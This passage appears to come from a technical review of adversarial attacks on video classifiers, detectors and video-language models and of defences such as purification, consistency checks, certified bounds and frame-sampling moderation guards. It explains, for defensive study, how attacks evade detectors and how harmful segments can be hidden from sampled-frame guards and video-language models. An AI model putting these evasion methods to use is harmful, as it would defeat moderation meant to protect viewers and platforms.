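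Running this search on every frame made detection take 3.3 times as long. Themis therefore searches only key frames, which make up 10% of the video, and uses optical flow to estimate where the patch has moved in the others. This reduced the extra time to between 15.5% and 25%, depending on the object detector.

On videos of people wearing an adversarial T-shirt, an undefended detector found the people only 4.4% of the time. With Themis, the rate rose to at least 93.8%. Small errors in the optical flow did little harm, because covering most of a patch is usually enough to disable it.

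Han and colleagues tested an adaptive attack on still images, in which the patch had to avoid causing strong first-layer responses. Themis's detection rate fell to 82.1%, but the attack's success rate fell to 7.9%, so hiding the patch made it much weaker. The test did not cover the optical flow step, where a printed pattern could also cause errors if Themis uses a neural network to estimate the flow.

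### Training a classifier to tolerate several attacks

Adversarial training changes the model and leaves the perturbation in the video. Its main weakness is that protection against one kind of attack often does not extend to others. In *Defending Against Multiple and Unforeseen Adversarial Videos*, Lo and Patel trained a classifier on PGD attacks, which change every pixel slightly. This raised its accuracy under PGD from 3.3% to 49%, but its accuracy was only 5% when the attacker placed a strongly altered rectangle in each frame.

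Training on both attacks together causes a different problem. Many networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale the values passing through them using averages from the training data. Clean videos, slightly perturbed videos and videos with a rectangle have different averages, so one shared set fits none of them well. Lo and Patel's network, MultiBN, has three separate normalisation branches, one for each kind of video, and shares all its other parameters. A small classifier estimates which kind of video has arrived and weights the branches accordingly:

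z = ρ₁z₁ + ρ₂z₂ + ρ₃z₃,

where zₖ is the output of branch k and the weights ρₖ add up to 1.

The test on UCF-101 included two attacks that were absent from training. One strongly altered a border around each frame, and the other altered 100 pixels scattered across the frame. The attacker had full access to the network, including the classifier that weights the branches.

| Training | Clean | PGD | Rectangle | Border | Scattered pixels | Right in all five cases |
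|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean videos only | 89.0% | 3.3% | 0.5% | 1.6% | 8.4% | 0% |
| PGD only | 78.6% | 49.0% | 5.0% | 0.6% | 67.1% | 0.3% |
| Clean, PGD and rectangle, shared normalisation | 68.9% | 38.1% | 51.4% | 18.5% | 49.6% | 17.3% |
| Clean, PGD and rectangle, separate branches (MultiBN) | 74.2% | 44.6% | 58.6% | 44.3% | 53.7% | 34.8% |

Separate branches doubled the share of videos that the network classified correctly in all five cases, but only to about a third, and accuracy on clean videos fell by almost 15 points. Much of that loss came from choosing the wrong branch. When Lo and Patel selected the correct branch by hand, clean accuracy was 83.7%. On HMDB-51, a smaller and harder dataset, MultiBN classified only 5% of videos correctly in all five cases.

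### Purifying a clip with a generative model

Since 2025, research on repair has turned to generative models, which have learned what ordinary video looks like. A diffusion model learns to turn noise into video one small step at a time. To purify a clip, the defence first adds enough noise to drown the perturbation and then has the model remove the noise. In the standard form, the noisy clip is

zₜ = √ᾱₜ · z₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε,

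where z₀ is an encoded version of the original, ε is random noise, and ᾱₜ falls from 1 towards 0 as the number of steps t grows. At ᾱₜ = 0.9, the original keeps about 95% of its strength and the noise has a strength of about 32%. More noise hides more of the perturbation but also destroys more of the scene.

VideoPure cleans a video with a model that generates whole clips, because cleaning frames one at a time ignores the connections between them. To limit the damage to the scene, it replaces random noise with noise that the model predicts from the clip. This step alone restored the perturbation along with the picture, and accuracy under PGD attack was only 36.6%. Copying the first frame's predicted noise to all the others raised accuracy to 94.1%. VideoPure also pushes the cleaned frames away from the originals, while using optical flow to keep neighbouring frames consistent. It then takes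 a vote across the classifier's predictions for seven versions of the clip from different stages of the process.

With one of two classifiers on UCF-101, the full method classified 94.1% of videos correctly under PGD and 96% of clean videos. Jiang and colleagues reported 100% accuracy under an adaptive version of PGD. This cannot be the worst case, because an attacker who knows the defence could still use ordinary PGD, which succeeded on 5.9% of videos. When the maximum perturbation was four times as large, accuracy fell to 73.3% under ordinary PGD but stayed at 100% under the adaptive version.

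The adaptive attack probably searched in the wrong direction, because it calculated how to change each pixel by assuming that purification leaves the video almost unchanged. That is a poor assumption for a method that deliberately pushes frames away from the originals. An attack that estimated the effect of purification more precisely lowered accuracy to 89.1%, and a stronger combination of attacks lowered it to 73.3% on a sample of 30 videos. TT, which uses no knowledge of the defence, lowered it to 55.4%. These lower figures are better guides to VideoPure's strength. MultiBN's accuracies are lower still but, as expected, they fell as perturbations grew and fell further when attackers had full access.

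A newer method, *FMVP* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), damages the perturbation more directly by replacing random pixel values with noise. A trained network then moves the result towards the clean video in a few steps. Replacing 50% to 60% of the values worked best. The training gives more weight to broad shapes than to fine detail, where perturbations tend to be concentrated.

Averaged over two datasets, versions of FMVP trained on the attack they faced restored the correct label for 87.5% of videos attacked with PGD and 89.5% of those attacked with CW, which uses very small changes. A general version, trained on no attack, restored 83.5% and 85.5%. The general version did best against DiffHammer, an adaptive attack designed for this kind of defence, but it restored only 32%. DiffPure, an earlier diffusion method, restored 8.5% to 12%, and shuffling restored 5.5%. Tang and colleagues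 did not include VideoPure in the comparison.

Purification takes much longer than the detectors' simple checks. VideoPure took 8.5 seconds to purify a 32-frame clip on a single graphics card, so a ten-minute video with 15,000 frames would take about 66 minutes at that rate. FMVP took 1.44 seconds per clip on a newer card, compared with 36 seconds for the slower version of DiffPure.

### When there is no perturbation to remove

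All these experiments used action classifiers or object detectors. The September 2026 study by Zhu and colleagues asked whether such repairs help video-language models against a different kind of attack. An input-level defence, in their terms, changes the pixels of frames that the system has already sampled. An observation-level attack hides harmful footage from the model by exploiting how the system samples frames, compresses them into visual tokens and combines them with text. It doesn't need a carefully computed perturbation. With an input-level defence in place, the model's answer is

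y = h(g(d(V_S)), q),

where V_S is the set of sampled frames, d the defence, g the visual encoder and token compression, h the language model and q the question. The defence acts after sampling and before compression, so it can neither recover a missing frame nor control which details survive as tokens.

Zhu and colleagues distinguished omission, in which few or no harmful frames reach the model, from suppression, in which the model receives harmful frames but loses their content internally. Their three omission attacks inserted a short harmful clip that the sampler was likely to miss. Two of these targeted samplers that choose frames by relevance to the question. The two suppression attacks put harmful footage in every frame, either in a small window or as a semi-transparent layer. A person could easily see the footage in both cases.

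Three of the five models were from the LLaVA family, with 7 or 32 billion parameters, and the other two were ShareGPT4Video and VideoLLaMA3. The eleven defences included DiffPure, VideoPure, the compression networks Jia and colleagues used for spatial repair, and a method that removes patches. Zhu and colleagues combined every model, defence and attack with three kinds of content (sexual, criminal and violent), which gave 825 combinations with 100 videos each. Because the undefended models had missed the harm in every video, the detection rate without a defence was zero by design.

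The defences recovered very little. On average, the models recognised the harmful content in 4.9% of omission cases and 3% of suppression cases. The choice of defence explained only 3.1% of the variation in detection rates, compared with 25.4% for the choice of model. The 32-billion-parameter LLaVA model averaged 8.2% and VideoLLaMA3 7.9%, but one of the smaller LLaVA models averaged 0.1%. A few combinations did much better. With patch removal, for example, the large LLaVA model recognised 41% of the sexual content in one of the omission attacks.

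Even these rates may overstate detection, because Zhu and colleagues counted a refusal to answer as a detection. They also measured only harmful videos, so the results do not show how often a defended model would wrongly flag a safe one.

Some defences made the harmful content harder to recognise. Zhu and colleagues used a separate image-text model to measure how recognisable the content was in the frames before and after each defence. No defence increased this measure by more than 1.3%. VideoPure reduced it most, by 21.1% for omission and 29.3% for suppression. Its generative model had removed part of the evidence of harmful content along with the detail.

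To find out where the rest was lost, they reduced or removed token compression in all five models and repeated the suppression attacks with DiffPure and the patch remover. The average detection rate rose from 4.8% to 11%. For sexual content, it rose by 28 percentage points on VideoLLaMA3 and 14.8 on the large LLaVA model. Compression was therefore discarding some of the evidence, but the models still missed about nine in ten harmful videos after it was reduced or removed.

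These results also show a limit of the older methods, because even a perfect repair leaves a harmful scene in the video. Temporal repair and Themis rely on neighbouring frames, so they would also have to run before sampling, and the system could still lose the harmful frames or details afterwards. Zhu and colleagues recommend samplers that guarantee coverage of important segments and compression that preserves small or faint details.

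The study excluded adversarial training because that changes the model. Work on still images gives more encouraging evidence that purification can counter ordinary pixel perturbations. *Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models* (2025) describes a method that adjusts the amount of noise to suit each image. The method outperformed earlier defences at captioning and answering questions on three models.

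## Perturbations that stay smooth over time

Suppose a classifier labels all 40 frames of an archery clip as bowling. The index α, the share of frames whose label differs from both neighbours, is then zero. A genuine bowling clip also scores zero, so no threshold on α can separate the two. An attacker doesn't need every frame to agree, because with the threshold of 0.175 that Jia and colleagues chose, a 40-frame clip can contain six of these exception frames and still pass as clean.

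The same gap affects every check that compares a model's outputs with one another, because outputs can agree and still be wrong. The detectors described earlier worked when the attacks happened to produce disagreement. An attacker usually computes a perturbation by minimising a loss, a number that falls as the model's output gets closer to the wrong answer. If the loss doesn't account for the detector, it doesn't penalise disagreement between frames. An adaptive attack adds a term that falls as the detector's suspicion score falls, and searches for a perturbation that makes both terms low.

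One successful adaptive attack proves that a defence can fail, but an unsuccessful one may mean either that no suitable perturbation exists or that the search was poor. The search was probably poor when VideoPure did better under an adaptive attack than under an ordinary one. Jia and colleagues tested α only against black-box attacks, as *Defending Against Multiple and Unforeseen Adversarial Videos* also points out, so there is no adaptive-attack evidence for it at all.

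### Roughness and the flickering attack

Two simple quantities describe how smooth a perturbation is over time. If δₜ is the perturbation on frame t, they are

first difference = δₜ₊₁ − δₜ,

second difference = δₜ₋₁ − 2δₜ + δₜ₊₁.

The first difference is the change from one frame to the next, and the second is the change in that change. Suppose an attacker adds the same number of brightness levels to every pixel of a frame:

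| Added to four successive frames | First differences | Second differences |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 4, 4 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 0, 2, 4, 6 | 2, 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| 4, −4, 4, −4 | −8, 8, −8 | 16, −16 |

These quantities determine how much of a perturbation the detectors can detect. PAT's transition frame, the average of the two neighbouring frames minus the current one, is half the second difference of the video, so a steady ramp, as in the second row, adds nothing to it. In AdvIT's pseudo frames, moving the pixels does not change a uniform offset, so comparing the current frame with a prediction from the previous frame reveals only the offset's first difference.

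The flickering attack keeps both differences small. In *Over-the-Air Adversarial Flickering Attacks against Video Recognition Networks*, Pony, Naeh and Mannor (2020) added one colour offset to each frame, with separate values for red, green and blue. A 90-frame clip for the I3D classifier contains about 13.5 million pixel values, but the attack adjusts only 270 numbers. To make the flicker harder to notice, its loss penalises large offsets and the squares of both differences.

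They reported roughness as the average absolute first difference, and thickness as the average absolute size of the offset. Both are percentages of the full range of pixel values:

| Perturbation | Classifier | Fooling rate | Thickness | Roughness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate for each video | I3D | 100% | 1.0% | 0.83% |
| Separate for each video | R(2+1)D | 93.0% | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| Separate for each action | I3D | 90.2% | 13.0% | 10.6% |
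| Same for all videos | I3D | 93.0% | 15.5% | 15.7% |
| Same for all videos | R(2+1)D | 79.0% | 18.1% | 21.0% |
| Same for all videos | R3D | 90.3% | 17.8% | 25.5% |
| Same for all videos | MC3 | 77.1% | 18.3% | 24.5% |
| Same for all videos, starting at any frame | I3D | 83.1% | 18.0% | 14.0% |

On the usual scale of 0 to 255, a roughness of 0.83% is a change of about two brightness levels per frame, and 15.7% is about 40. A perturbation tailored to one video could therefore be very smooth and still fool I3D every time. A perturbation that had to work on all videos was much rougher.

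The version in the last row shows how a rough perturbation might still evade AdvIT. AdvIT predicts each frame from the one before, so the predicted clip carries the original flicker one frame late. Pony and colleagues trained this version to work at any delay, so the classifier should often give the same wrong answer for both clips, and AdvIT would find little disagreement. Besides the classifiers' low confidence, this may be another reason AdvIT did so badly against the flickering attack in Mumcu and Yilmaz's test.

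The attack also works in the physical world. Pony and colleagues played the colour pattern through a smart light bulb while a person performed actions in front of a camera. They had to make the pattern smoother because a bulb takes time to brighten and dim. In one recording, I3D's prediction changed from ironing to drawing while the bulb was flickering. The universal version was visible to people in the room. The camera records every frame already altered, so a detector has no clean original to recover.

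### AdvIT's adaptive test

Xiao et al. did test AdvIT against an attacker who knew about it. The attacker's loss had one term for the current frame and another for the pseudo frames that AdvIT builds from earlier frames:

loss = ℓ(g(Xₜ + Eₜ), Y) + (1/30) Σ_z Σᵢ ℓ(g(warp(R(Xₜ₋ᵢ, Xₜ + Eₜ) + n_z, Xₜ₋ᵢ)), Y).

Here Xₜ is the current frame, Eₜ its perturbation, g the protected model and Y the wrong output that the attacker wants. R estimates the optical flow between two frames, and ℓ measures how far an output is from Y. The inner sum covers the k earlier frames, and the outer one covers 30 draws of the random noise n_z. (The supplement prints the second term without g, probably by mistake, since ℓ compares a model's output with Y.)

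The first term makes the model wrong about the current frame, and the second makes it wrong about the pseudo frames in the same way, so the outputs agree.

AdvIT adds fresh noise to the flow every time it runs, so the attacker cannot predict the exact pseudo frame it will build. A perturbation that works for one draw of the noise may fail on the next, so the attacker averages over 30 draws at each step of the search, a technique called expectation over transformation. This reduces the random error in the search direction by a factor of √30, or about 5.5.

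The detection rate stayed almost the same. Xiao et al. also found it hard to mislead one flow estimator with a perturbation computed for another, so keeping the choice of estimator secret would help an operator.

However, the formula gives the attacker very little control. The attacker perturbs only the current frame, so every pixel in a pseudo frame comes from a clean earlier frame Xₜ₋ᵢ. The attacker can influence only where those pixels go, by misleading the flow estimator. To succeed, the attacker has to rearrange them into a picture that the model gets wrong in one particular way, so a high detection rate in such a test is unsurprising.

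An attacker who uploads a video file can alter all of its frames. If the earlier frames are perturbed too, those perturbations move into the pseudo frames along with the pixels. The attacker then needs a perturbation that still works after the pixels have moved and blended, but doesn't have to mislead the flow estimator. Accurate flow might help the attacker by carrying a perturbation on a moving object to the right place in the next frame. Keeping the estimator secret would therefore offer less protection.

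Xiao et al. attacked earlier frames too in their other tests, but they computed each frame's perturbation independently, so warping was likely to disrupt the perturbations. Neither these tests nor the printed formula covers an attacker who perturbs several frames together so that the pseudo frames produce the same wrong output. If the adaptive experiment followed the formula, its result applies to an attacker who can change only one frame.

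Later attacks got past AdvIT without this kind of optimisation. Song, Cong and colleagues (2024), in *Correction-based Defense Against Adversarial Video Attacks via Discretization-Enhanced Video Compressive Sensing*, tested AdvIT on 3,911 videos attacked with three methods. U3D adds a smooth, computer-generated texture, StyleFool changes the visual style of the whole clip before refining the result, and Geo-Trap uses geometric transformations to guide its search. Across two classifiers, two datasets, and both targeted and untargeted attacks, AdvIT detected 9.2% to 31.2% of the attacked videos, with an unweighted average of about 16%. It wrongly flagged 3.2% of clean videos on one dataset and 4.1% on the other.

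Song and colleagues attribute the low detection rates to attacks that stay coherent over time, but their experiment does not isolate that cause. They used a fixed threshold and a different flow estimator from the original AdvIT, and their classifiers, like Mumcu and Yilmaz's, process whole clips. They were also proposing a competing defence. Still, two independent groups have now found that AdvIT misses many attacks on action classifiers, and neither group's attacks needed a loss term for evading it.

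Song and colleagues' own defence, SECVID, repairs frames without checking whether they are consistent with each other. It converts each frame into a representation made mostly of zeros, rounds the values to 1,024 typical ones, and rebuilds the picture. The rounding breaks up smooth perturbations. With SECVID, the classifiers labelled 79.2% to 100% of the attacked videos correctly, but accuracy on clean videos fell by 2.2 to 4.6 percentage points. Song and colleagues also tried patches that targeted the conversion step, but the main figures come from attacks designed without SECVID in mind. Like AdvIT's early results, they may not hold against attacks designed to defeat the defence.

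### Attacking the flow estimate

Adding optical flow to a system does not stop an attacker from using gradients, which show how the output responds to a small change in each pixel. *Adversarial Attacks for Optical Flow-Based Action Recognition Classifiers* (2018) describes an attack on action classifiers that receive optical flow as input. The attack calculates flow with a differentiable method, so it can trace gradients from the classifier's output back to the video frames. Altering a single frame was often enough to fool the classifier. Perturbations computed on one classifier also substantially affected another that the attacker could not inspect.

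Many attacks obviously distort the flow field, so an operator could detect them by checking the flow. *Consistent Semantic Attacks on Optical Flow* (Koren, Talker and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack designed to avoid this. It changes the estimated motion of chosen objects, such as all the cars in a scene, and includes a term that keeps the rest of the flow close to normal. An adaptive attack on AdvIT takes the same approach, but evades a check on the model's outputs instead of a check on the flow.

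Protecting the estimator has proved difficult too. Ranjan and colleagues' printed patterns can mislead flow networks. *Detection Defenses* (Scheurer, Schmalfuss and colleagues, 2023) tested two methods, ILP and LGS, that find and remove such patches before the flow is estimated. Across a wide range of estimators, both methods made the flow less accurate on clean scenes. They also made every estimator except FlowNetC less robust to patches. Adding either method to a consistency check could therefore cause more false alarms and weaken the defence against patches.

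### Whether smoothness weakens an attack

A consistency check would still be useful if smooth perturbations were much weaker than rough ones, because an attacker would then either fail to fool the model or set off the detector.

The flickering experiments show that making a perturbation smoother can require larger offsets. For one video that was difficult to attack, Pony and colleagues computed two perturbations that both fooled I3D. The one with the smallest offsets had a thickness of 2.97% and a roughness of 4.84%. The smoothest one had a thickness of 7.45% and a roughness of 2.20%. Reducing the roughness by more than half required offsets 2.5 times as large, although people noticed the smoother perturbation less.

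The attack depended on the order of the offsets, not on roughness alone. With offsets of up to 20% of the pixel range, the universal perturbation fooled I3D on 93% of videos. When Pony and colleagues shuffled the same offsets between frames and colour channels, which would normally make the pattern rougher, the fooling rate fell to 42%. This dependence on order may also explain why shuffling the frames partly undoes the attack.

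Two papers describe attacks designed to make neighbouring frames less consistent with each other. *Breaking Temporal Consistency* (2023) uses image models to compute a perturbation that makes the features of consecutive frames (the vectors a network computes from them) less similar. It then applies the same repeating perturbation to every video. The attack is meant to transfer, which means it should fool video models that the attacker cannot inspect.

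Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *From Pretrain to Pain*, had the same aim. Their attack, TVA, needs only a publicly available video encoder, and works on other models built on that encoder or a modified version of it. Its loss has three parts. The first pushes the features of the attacked video away from those of the clean one, and the second contrasts clean and attacked features across frames. The third makes neighbouring attacked frames less alike:

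L = (1/(T − 1)) Σ [1 − cos(zₜ, zₜ₊₁)],

where T is the number of frames, zₜ contains the features of attacked frame t, and the cosine is 1 when two sets of features point in the same direction. The attack tries to make L large.

Lu and colleagues tested the parts separately on four models that find actions in long videos. A standard score for this task, mean average precision, was about 50% without an attack. The table gives the average score with each combination, using two standard search methods, so lower figures mean a stronger attack:

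| Parts of the loss | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| First only | 10.98% | 9.93% |
| First and disagreement | 9.90% | 9.07% |
| First and contrast | 4.00% | 1.42% |
| All three | 3.32% | 1.23% |

Most of the gain came from the contrast between clean and attacked features. With that in place, the disagreement term lowered the score by only another 0.68 or 0.19 points, so an attacker who dropped it to avoid a consistency check would weaken the attack very little. With perturbations of up to 16 brightness levels, the full attack also changed 48.8% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's correct answers and 33.3% of GPT-5 mini's on an action recognition task. Lu and colleagues did not report how much the disagreement term contributed to those results.

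Two papers from 2026 suggest the opposite. Many video models pool or average information from several frames, which preserves what the frames share and weakens what differs between them. Averaging two frames that carry the same perturbation leaves it at full strength. If the perturbations are random and independent, averaging leaves about 71% of the original strength with two frames and about 35% with eight.

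*VIDDoS* (Tang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) uses this filtering to explain why attacks designed for still images do poorly on video-language models. Its attack places the same small patch in the same position on every frame, usually near a corner, to make the model write very long answers, which wastes computing power and delays the response. On one set of driving videos, LLaVA-NeXT-Video normally answered in about 28 tokens. Two attacks adapted from still images raised this to about 31 and 33, while the patch raised it to 334. Across three open models and three datasets, the largest increase in answer length was more than 205-fold.

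The patch replaces the pixels underneath it, so that area stays identical from frame to frame. PAT's transition frames would be blank there, apart from any effects of video compression, and AdvIT would probably carry the patch into its pseudo frames unchanged. The patch would look like a broadcaster's logo to a consistency check. The model also receives a repeated patch whichever frames it samples.

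These results do not show that consistency alone made the attack stronger. The patch was more concentrated than the perturbations it was compared with, and the attack used a different loss, designed to stop the model from finishing its answer. The attackers also had full access to each model, so they did not depend on transfer.

Huang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Delving into the Temporal Challenges of Unified Video Protection*, measured the effect of consistency more directly, though their perturbations are meant to stop others from using videos of a person to generate fake footage. Someone could try to remove this protection by averaging or interpolating neighbouring frames. Across seven such edits, perturbations computed independently for each frame lost nearly all their effect, while those that were more alike from frame to frame kept more of it.

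Repeating a single perturbation on every frame was too weak, however. Huang and colleagues therefore used a sequence in which each frame's perturbation is the average of all the earlier ones plus an adjustment of its own:

δₙ = (δ₁ + … + δₙ₋₁)/(n − 1) + θₙ.

The adjustment θₙ lets the perturbation vary, while the average keeps it similar to earlier ones. When a generator was fine-tuned on one set of protected videos, the perturbation reduced the similarity between generated faces and the real person from 0.598 to 0.077. The best earlier method reduced it only to 0.430.

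Differences in aims and models can explain much of the apparent conflict between the four papers. The attacks from 2023 and 2025 are meant to cause any error on an unfamiliar model, and disrupting the relation between frames is one way to do that. Tang and colleagues need a particular effect that lasts through a long answer, and Huang and colleagues target the encoder of a video generator, which compresses several frames into one set of values. Video-language models that pool frames over time also weaken perturbations that change between frames, which favours consistent ones. Other video-language models process each sampled frame separately, so a perturbation that changes between frames may lose much less strength.

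A defender therefore cannot assume that smoothness will hinder an attack. Smoothness made the flickering attack larger, but TVA would lose almost nothing by giving up disagreement, and consistency made Huang and colleagues' perturbations more durable. The experiments measured the strength of the perturbations, not how often a consistency detector would catch them.

### What a proven bound would add

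A proof could rule out every perturbation up to a given size, including smooth ones and ones no attacker has thought of. For a consistency check, it would have to show that any perturbation large enough to change the answer also raises the detector's score. The archery example shows that this is impossible for α alone. The proof would also have to show that no perturbation of that size can give all the frames the same wrong label, which is a claim about the classifier.

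*Robustness Guarantees for Deep Neural Networks on Videos* (Wu and Kwiatkowska, 2019) presents a method for proving such claims about classifiers that combine an image network with a recurrent one. For each video, the method estimates the maximum safe radius, the distance to the nearest altered version that receives a different label. The distance to any adversarial example is an upper bound on this radius. Establishing a lower bound requires a proof that no adversarial example is closer than that bound.

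The proof uses a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how quickly a network's score for a class can change as the input changes. If the correct class leads another by 6 points, and their scores can change by at most 2 and 1 points per unit of distance, the other class cannot overtake it within 6/(2 + 1) = 2 units. This allows Wu and Kwiatkowska to check a finite grid of altered videos and draw conclusions about all the videos between the grid points. They organise the search as a cooperative game in which one player chooses a pair of frames and the other changes the motion between them. The upper and lower bounds get closer as the search continues, and an operator can stop it at any time and use the current bounds.

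The guarantee covers changes in motion. Wu and Kwiatkowska alter the optical flow between frames and apply the result to the original video, so their altered versions contain the same pixels in different places. The guarantee doesn't cover a flickering light, which changes the pixels without moving anything. It also applies to only one video and one classifier at a time.

Another approach, randomised smoothing, does cover changes to pixel values. It runs a classifier on many copies of a video with random noise added, and takes the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the correct answer has probability p on noisy copies, that answer stays the most common for any perturbation with a total length (the square root of the sum of its squared values) below

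r = σ Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With pixel values from 0 to 1, σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the radius is about 1.16.

That is very small for a whole video. A 16-frame clip at 112×112 pixels has 602,112 colour values. A perturbation that changes each by 8 brightness levels out of 255, the limit in Song and colleagues' main tests, has a total length of about 24. A valid guarantee can therefore be too small to cover realistic attacks. In those tests, classifiers with randomised smoothing correctly labelled between 6.3% and 32.1% of attacked videos. Smoothing also reduced I3D's accuracy on clean UCF-101 videos from 87.6% to 53.8%.

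Video-language models make both approaches harder. Simple Lipschitz bounds multiply from layer to layer, so if each of 30 layers could double a change, the bound for the whole model would be about a billion, and the proven radius would be tiny. Randomised smoothing would require running a compute-intensive model many times for every question. Both methods also rely on a fixed list of labels, so a guarantee for free text would need a precise rule for when two answers mean the same thing.

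## What a guard can miss when it sees only sampled frames

A guard would miss harm that is absent from the frames it receives, even if no perturbation could fool it. The simplest design, a frame-level guard, samples frames from a video, classifies each one as a separate image, and combines the results into a verdict on the whole video. An operator can build one from an image classifier it already runs. The review site Yelp (2024) did this after it began letting users add videos to reviews, building its video model on the one that checks photos. Staff review the videos the model flags.

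A guard that sees only sampled frames can miss harmful content because the sampler skips every harmful frame, which denser sampling would fix. The harm may also lie in the order of events or in the sound. In that case, every frame looks harmless on its own, so sampling more frames does not help.

### Combining the verdicts

The strictest rule flags a video if any of its sampled frames scores above a threshold. This amounts to using the highest frame score:

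score(V) = max s(fₜ),

where s(fₜ) is the classifier's harm score for sampled frame t. Stream's *Video Moderation*, the documentation of a commercial moderation service, describes this rule. Other systems average the scores, or wait for several flagged frames in a row.

The choice matters most when the harm is brief. Take a one-minute video with one sampled frame per second. Suppose the classifier gives 0.95 to frames it considers harmful and 0.05 to all others, and flags a frame above 0.9, the starting threshold that Hive's *Visual Moderation* recommends to customers of another such service:

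| Video | Highest score | Average score | Longest run of flagged frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, with one mistaken frame | 0.95 | 0.065 | 1 |
| Harmful for three seconds | 0.95 | 0.095 | 3 |
| Three separate harmful flashes, one frame each | 0.95 | 0.095 | 1 |
| Harmful throughout | 0.95 | 0.95 | 60 |

The any-frame rule flags all four videos, including the safe one. Brief harm barely raises the average score, and the effect shrinks as the video gets longer. In a ten-minute video, the same three seconds would give an average of 0.055, compared with 0.05 for a video with no flagged frames. A rule that requires three flagged frames in a row accepts the safe video and catches the three-second segment, but misses the separate flashes.

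Averaging frame scores comes from work on classifiers that identify a video's main themes, where *YouTube-8M* (2016) uses it to reduce the effect of outliers. But a guard has to find outliers, such as three seconds of violence in an hour-long cooking video.

*Selecting Relevant Web Trained Concepts for Automated Event Retrieval* (2015) proposes a compromise that divides the video into equal parts, averages the highest score from each, then repeats this with different numbers of parts and adds up the results. With six ten-second parts, a three-second segment that falls within one part scores 0.20 instead of 0.095. However, the single mistaken frame also scores 0.20, so the method still cannot distinguish a short harmful segment from an error on one frame.

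Requiring several flagged frames in a row suits footage in which false alarms are a serious problem. The system in *Automatic Handgun Detection Alarm in Videos Using Deep Learning* (2017) raises an alarm only after it detects a pistol in a set number of successive frames. It found the pistol in 27 test scenes, after an average of 0.2 seconds. An alarm can be that fast only if the frames are close together in time.

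### Gaps between frames

Suppose a guard samples one frame every D seconds, and a harmful segment lasts d seconds, where d is less than D. The segment can contain at most one sampled frame. If it falls at a random point in the video, it contains one with probability d/D, so

P(missed) = 1 − d/D.

With 32 frames from an hour of video, D is 112.5 seconds, and the sampler misses a ten-second segment about 91% of the time. Sampling once per second would catch at least nine frames of it, but the guard would then have to classify 3,600 frames, and could make a mistake on each. If it wrongly flags a safe frame with probability p, its errors are independent, and one flagged frame is enough, then it flags a safe video of n frames with probability

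P(false alarm) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

The table applies both formulas to an hour of video, with a per-frame false-positive rate of 0.1%:

| Frames sampled | Gap between frames | Chance of missing a ten-second segment | Chance of flagging a safe video |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 112.5 seconds | 91% | 3.2% |
| 120 | 30 seconds | 67% | 11% |
| 360 | 10 seconds | 0% | 30% |
| 3,600 | 1 second | 0% | 97% |

If one flagged frame is enough to flag a video, a classifier that checks one frame per second could wrongly flag no more than about one frame in 360,000 to keep false alarms to 1% of safe hour-long videos. An operator could instead require three flagged frames in a row, but the guard could then miss longer stretches of harm. With 32 frames sampled evenly from an hour, the frames are about 112 seconds apart, so the harm would have to last at least 225 seconds to appear in three in a row.

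The formula for missed segments applies when harmful segments are placed at random. An uploader who knows that the guard samples evenly spaced frames can place a segment between two of them and evade it every time. If the guard starts sampling at a random moment, the chance of a miss returns to 1 − d/D, but the uploader can keep trying with new copies. A guard can also choose frames by event instead of spacing them evenly, as *SafeWatch* (Chen, Pinto and colleagues, 2024) does.

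How much a gap between sampled frames matters depends on whether a model or a person receives the video. If a guard checks exactly the frames that a video-language model will process, a segment that falls between them cannot influence the model's answer. But people who watch the video will still see that segment, and the model's answer may not warn them about it. Cao, Song and colleagues found in *Failures to Surface Harmful Contents in Video Large Language Models* (2025) that video-language models often fail to mention clearly visible harmful content, partly because they sample frames sparsely.

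### Errors that come in groups

The 97% figure assumes independent errors, but a classifier that mistakes a toy gun for a real one will probably repeat the mistake as long as the toy stays in view.

In the extreme case, the classifier gives every frame of a shot the same verdict and wrongly flags 0.1% of safe shots. An hour of video with 600 shots then gives it 600 independent chances to make a mistake, not 3,600:

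| Errors in a safe hour of video | Share of videos flagged | Average number of flagged frames in a flagged video |
|---|---|---|
| Independent for each frame | 97% | 3.7 |
| Shared within 600 six-second shots | 45% | 8 |
| Shared within 60 one-minute shots | 5.8% | 62 |
| Shared across one continuous shot | 0.1% | 3,600 |

The classifier wrongly flags an average of 3.6 frames per video in all four cases. When these errors are correlated, they are concentrated in fewer videos, so the any-frame rule wrongly flags fewer videos than it would if the errors were independent.

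Waiting for several flagged frames in a row also helps less when errors are correlated. If errors were independent, a rule requiring three in a row would flag only about four in a million safe hour-long videos. If errors were shared within six-second shots, each would last for six frames, and the rule would still flag 45% of the videos. Real classifiers fall somewhere between these extremes, and the rule can remove isolated errors like the flicker that Shankar and colleagues measured.

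Missed detections come in groups too. Suppose a classifier recognises a harmful frame 80% of the time and checks ten frames from a ten-second segment. It would almost never miss the segment if its errors were independent, but if whatever makes it miss one frame makes it miss all ten, it misses the segment 20% of the time. An operator therefore cannot calculate either error rate for videos from the per-frame rate alone, and has to test the guard on whole videos of realistic length.

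According to AWS's *How to decide between Amazon Rekognition image and video API*, Amazon's video service uses the same model as its image service and then filters out noisy false positives. AWS compared the two services on 200 videos, at two frames per second for both, and described their accuracy as similar. It gave no error rates, so it is unclear whether the filter helps.

### Harm that no single frame shows

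In a hypothetical clip, someone drops a tablet into an absent companion's glass, and the companion returns and drinks from it. One frame shows a hand above a glass and another shows a person drinking, and an image classifier would flag neither. The harm is apparent only to a viewer who connects the two frames in the right order.

Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Temporal Moderation Gap* that a guard which ignores frame order cannot distinguish a harmful clip from a harmless shuffled copy of it. The highest and average frame scores do not depend on order, so a guard that checks every frame and uses either one gives both clips the same score. If it accepts the harmless copy, it must also accept the harmful original, whatever its threshold. Requiring several flagged frames in a row makes order matter, but it cannot help when the classifier flags no frames.

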